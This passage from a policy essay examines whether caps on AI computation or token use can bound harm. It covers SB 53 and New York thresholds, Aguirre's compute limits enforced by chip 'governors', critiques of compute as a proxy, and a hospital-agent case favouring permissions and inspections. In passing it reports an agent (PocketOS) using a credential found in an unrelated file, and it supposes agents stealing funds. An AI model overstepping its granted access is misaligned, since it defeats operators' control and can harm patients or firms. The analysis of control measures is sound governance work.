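New York's law uses the same definition. A draft bill that Anthropic has sent to American lawmakers reuses the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026).

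A cap on volume is a poor way to address the risk these laws describe, because their definition refers to a "single incident". If an agent steals $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, and each theft is a separate incident, it takes $2 billion without coming near the threshold. A cap that halved the number of thefts would save $1 billion but make no difference under the definition. If another agent moves $1.5 billion out of one company's account in a single transfer, that theft exceeds the threshold, and a cap that allows even one transfer wouldn't prevent it.

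MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft of SB 53 counted losses from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, the 1,000 thefts could have counted together, and a cap of 400 would have kept the total to $800 million. But the draft was weaker in requiring more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

A developer could still make two arguments for caps under the final text. SB 53 doesn't define "incident", so a court might treat a coordinated series of thefts as a single incident. Its definition of catastrophic risk also covers only a *material* risk, and a cap that made a $1.5 billion theft extremely unlikely might bring the risk below that standard. The developer would then need evidence of how likely the theft was under the cap, which the cap's size alone wouldn't provide.

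SB 53 has a lower threshold for reporting. A developer must tell the state within 15 days about a *critical safety incident*, which includes a loss of control that kills or injures one person. New York's category includes the same event, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. One harmful act is enough to trigger the duty, so a limit on the number of acts is little help in predicting whether a developer will ever have to report one.

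### Aguirre's limits on computation

The best-developed case for writing caps into law comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) calls for a hard limit on the computation used to train a neural network and a bound on how fast the network runs. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his later essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes starting limits of $10^{27}$ floating-point operations in total and $10^{20}$ a second in use. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

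Aguirre argues that governments can enforce a limit on computation much more easily than a limit on what software does. Anyone can copy software and send it across a border, but advanced AI chips are scarce and only a handful of companies can make them. Regulators can count and audit the operations those chips perform.

The chips could enforce the limit themselves. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, would license a small amount of computation at a time, and the model would stop if the next licence did not arrive. The governor would need data on usage, but no access to the model or its users' data.

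An inspector could therefore check the limit without understanding how the model works or predicting what it will do. Tests of what a model can do are less conclusive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, points out that proving a model lacks an ability is far harder than showing that it has one.

Aguirre wants to prevent runaway superintelligence, in which AI systems build better AI systems until people can no longer control the result. He expects this to take enormous amounts of computation, and caps are best suited to resource-intensive harms.

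Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* counts computation in a way designed to limit systems that keep working from their own output. The total for any output includes the computation used to train the model and any other model that supplied its training data. It also includes the computation behind earlier outputs that the system built on, back to the last point where a person significantly changed the input. Even if its training had used no computation, a system that kept working from its own output at the maximum rate of $10^{20}$ operations per second would reach the limit of $10^{27}$ operations in $10^7$ seconds, or about 116 days. The system would then have to stop, or a person would have to step in.

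For an ordinary agent, the limits are too high to matter. The rate limit is equivalent to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. According to leaked figures that Aguirre cites, GPT-4 uses 560 trillion operations per token. If each token takes that much computation, a system at the limit could write about 179,000 tokens a second, or almost 1,800 commands of 100 tokens each.

Aguirre concedes that the limits "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems", and describes computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He thinks that unless the limit were quite low, it would be unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to cause severe disruption.

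He therefore adds liability rules and safety standards. A developer could escape the strictest liability by using no more than a tenth of the computation the caps allow, and would need only credible estimates of its computation to qualify. But before releasing a system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, even a developer that had stayed under the caps would need approval for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence, guaranteeing that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level.

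### Computation as a proxy for risk

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led research at the non-profit arm of the AI company Cohere, criticized the use of computation as a proxy for risk. She found no clear scientific support for it and called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*

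*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out several reasons why training computation fails as a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Developers can get a comparable model with much less computation by training it on a stronger model's answers. Modifying an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it originally. Letting a model do more computation when it answers can also change how dangerous it is, without any extra training.

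Some dangerous models need little computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug discovery tool. When researchers made it search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

Aguirre accepted that the thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want, but told ABC News that this was a poor reason to do nothing. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, defended an earlier bill's threshold as a clear way to exempt models that can't cause critical harm. The governor vetoed that bill, but SB 53 uses the same figure of $10^{26}$ operations.

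Hooker was criticising training thresholds, but her objection applies even more strongly to caps on an agent in use. The number of tokens in a command doesn't indicate what the command destroys, while training computation is at least roughly related to a model's abilities. But one of the reasons given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* partly supports such caps. If a model can do more with more computation, limiting that computation also limits what it can do, as AISI found with long attacks.

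The Institute for Law and AI's article takes a middle position and recommends treating a training threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The EU AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk, which obliges the developer to test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if it finds the model equally capable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also defends this approach and likewise calls thresholds one tool among many.

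The table shows how far the main arguments about training computation apply to an agent's token use.

| Argument about training computation | Does it apply to an agent in use? |
|---|---|
| Developers can count it and estimate it in advance | Partly. Providers count every token, but use varies widely between runs |
| Outsiders can check it from billing records | Yes, if the records cover every account and machine |
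| More of it usually makes a model more capable | Partly. Long tasks need more tokens, but a deletion needs very few |
| Only large companies can afford enough to be dangerous | No. A small clinic can afford an agent that can wipe its records |
| Better methods reduce the amount needed | Yes |

The fourth row is the main reason a token threshold would be a poor way to choose which agents to examine. A rule covering only agents that use more than 100 million tokens a day would apply to a software company rewriting its product but miss a hospital agent using 2 million. Regulators could choose better by considering how many records an agent can alter, how much money it can move or how many people it can alert.

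Those facts describe a whole system, and a model's developer may not know them. The same model could answer questions in one building and control drug pumps in another. Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related criticism of laws that regulate individual models, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware.

### Limiting the domain and the effects

A proposal called *Bounded AI* would restrict a system's abilities and effects directly, so that it is very useful in one field but too limited in other ways to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an existing example. It has helped biologists greatly and cannot act on anything else.

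The developer of a Bounded AI system would specify how large the system's effects could be and how reliably people could interrupt them, separately for inside and outside its field. The limits outside the field would usually be stricter, because people have less control there. The specification succeeds if someone can conclude from it that using the system won't cause unacceptable damage.

A token quota would supply little of what a bounded-operation requirement would need. It makes a system easier to interrupt, but it gives no information about how large the effects could be before someone does.

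Proving that an AI system is bounded is much harder than proving that it has a cap. Nobody has a reliable way to give a general-purpose model strong abilities in one field and weak ones everywhere else, and a model's abilities can grow when someone connects it to new tools. In some fields the useful abilities and the dangerous ones are almost the same. Supporters of bounded AI say this is true of medical research and software for life-critical systems, and they accept that a developer who doesn't understand a field well can't bound a system's effects in it. AI companies also have strong commercial reasons to keep building general systems.

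Permissions and per-action limits avoid part of this difficulty. They restrict effects, as Bounded AI would, but ordinary software enforces them regardless of the model's capabilities or tendencies. They also share the qualities that make caps attractive to regulators. For example, "one record per request" is a numerical limit that the record system can enforce from outside the model and an inspector can test without understanding the model.

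### A token quota for a hospital agent

Suppose a developer sells a hospital an agent that updates patients' records after appointments. The agent can change any field in any of 300,000 records. The hospital needs 200 updates a day, and an ordinary update uses 10,000 tokens, so the developer sets a quota of 2 million tokens a day and offers it as proof that the agent's operation is bounded.

The shortest useful request specifies a patient, a field and a new value, which takes about 50 tokens, so the quota allows at most 40,000 requests a day. But if the record system accepts bulk changes, a single request could alter all 300,000 records. The table sorts the statements the developer might want to make.

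| Statement | Does the quota support it? | What else the hospital would need |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses at most 2 million tokens a day | Yes | Proof that the quota covers every copy of the agent and any agent it delegates to |
| Its model calls cost at most $40 a day | Yes, at $20 or less per million tokens | A fixed price |
| It sends at most 40,000 change requests a day | Yes, if each takes at least 50 tokens | A test of the shortest request that the system accepts |
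| It alters at most 40,000 records a day | No | A rule that each request can change only one record |
| Staff can reverse any change to a record | No | A history of changes that the agent can't edit, and practice in restoring from it |
| It can't send records outside the hospital | No | Network rules that block outside connections, and tests of those rules |
| No single change can seriously injure a patient | No | Limits on which fields it can change, and evidence that staff catch dangerous errors |

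The last statement matters most. If the agent misreads a letter and deletes a patient's penicillin allergy, a doctor who relies on the record might prescribe penicillin, and the patient could die. The deletion uses 50 tokens, one 40,000th of the daily quota. Restoring the record the next morning might be too late. The quota would limit harm only if the harm each token could cause had a known and tolerable ceiling, which it doesn't here.

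SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk might not cover a hospital AI agent's error, even if it seriously injured 60 patients. The agent would have been using permissions the hospital gave it, so it wouldn't have evaded anyone's control, and an unintentional error is unlikely to count as murder or assault. A legal duty to bound an AI system's operation that used this definition would therefore exclude some of the accidents it was most needed for.

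The hospital could reduce the danger by narrowing what the agent can do. It might let the agent change appointment notes and contact details directly, one record per request, up to 200 records a day. For allergies, medicines and blood groups, the agent could only propose a change, and the old entry would stay in force until a pharmacist or doctor confirmed the new one.

If every direct change on one day were wrong and each took ten minutes to correct, the hospital would lose about 33 hours of staff time. The rate limit of 200 changes a day is useful here because each change can now do much less damage. The hospital would still need to check that the "safe" fields are safe. A wrong phone number could stop a patient from hearing about a cancer diagnosis, so the system might send a message to the old number whenever the agent changes it.

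An inspector could test most of these limits without running the model. The inspector would use the agent's account on a test copy of the records and try to delete an allergy, change two records in one request and make a 201st change in a day. If the test system refuses all three, a live system with the same settings will refuse them too, whatever the model writes. The inspector should also search the agent's machine for other credentials, since the PocketOS agent used one it found in an unrelated file. These checks should be repeated after each change to the software.

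The confirmation step is harder to verify because it depends on people. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command. The hospital could measure its own staff by planting errors in proposed changes to fictional patients' records. Suppose pharmacists catch 285 of 300, or 95%. If the agent proposes 50 changes a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, it will make about 18 dangerous proposals a year, and the pharmacists will miss about one of them.

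The developer could then truthfully say that it expects about one dangerous change a year, but not that such a change is impossible. A legislature would have to decide whether a duty to bound operation allows any rate above zero and, if so, how high the rate can be.

It would also have to decide who owes the duty. The developer controls the token quota, but the hospital decides which fields the agent can change. If only the developer owed the duty, a quota might be the only limit it could promise to enforce. The developer could instead refuse to supply the agent until the hospital had set the narrower permissions and passed the inspector's tests.
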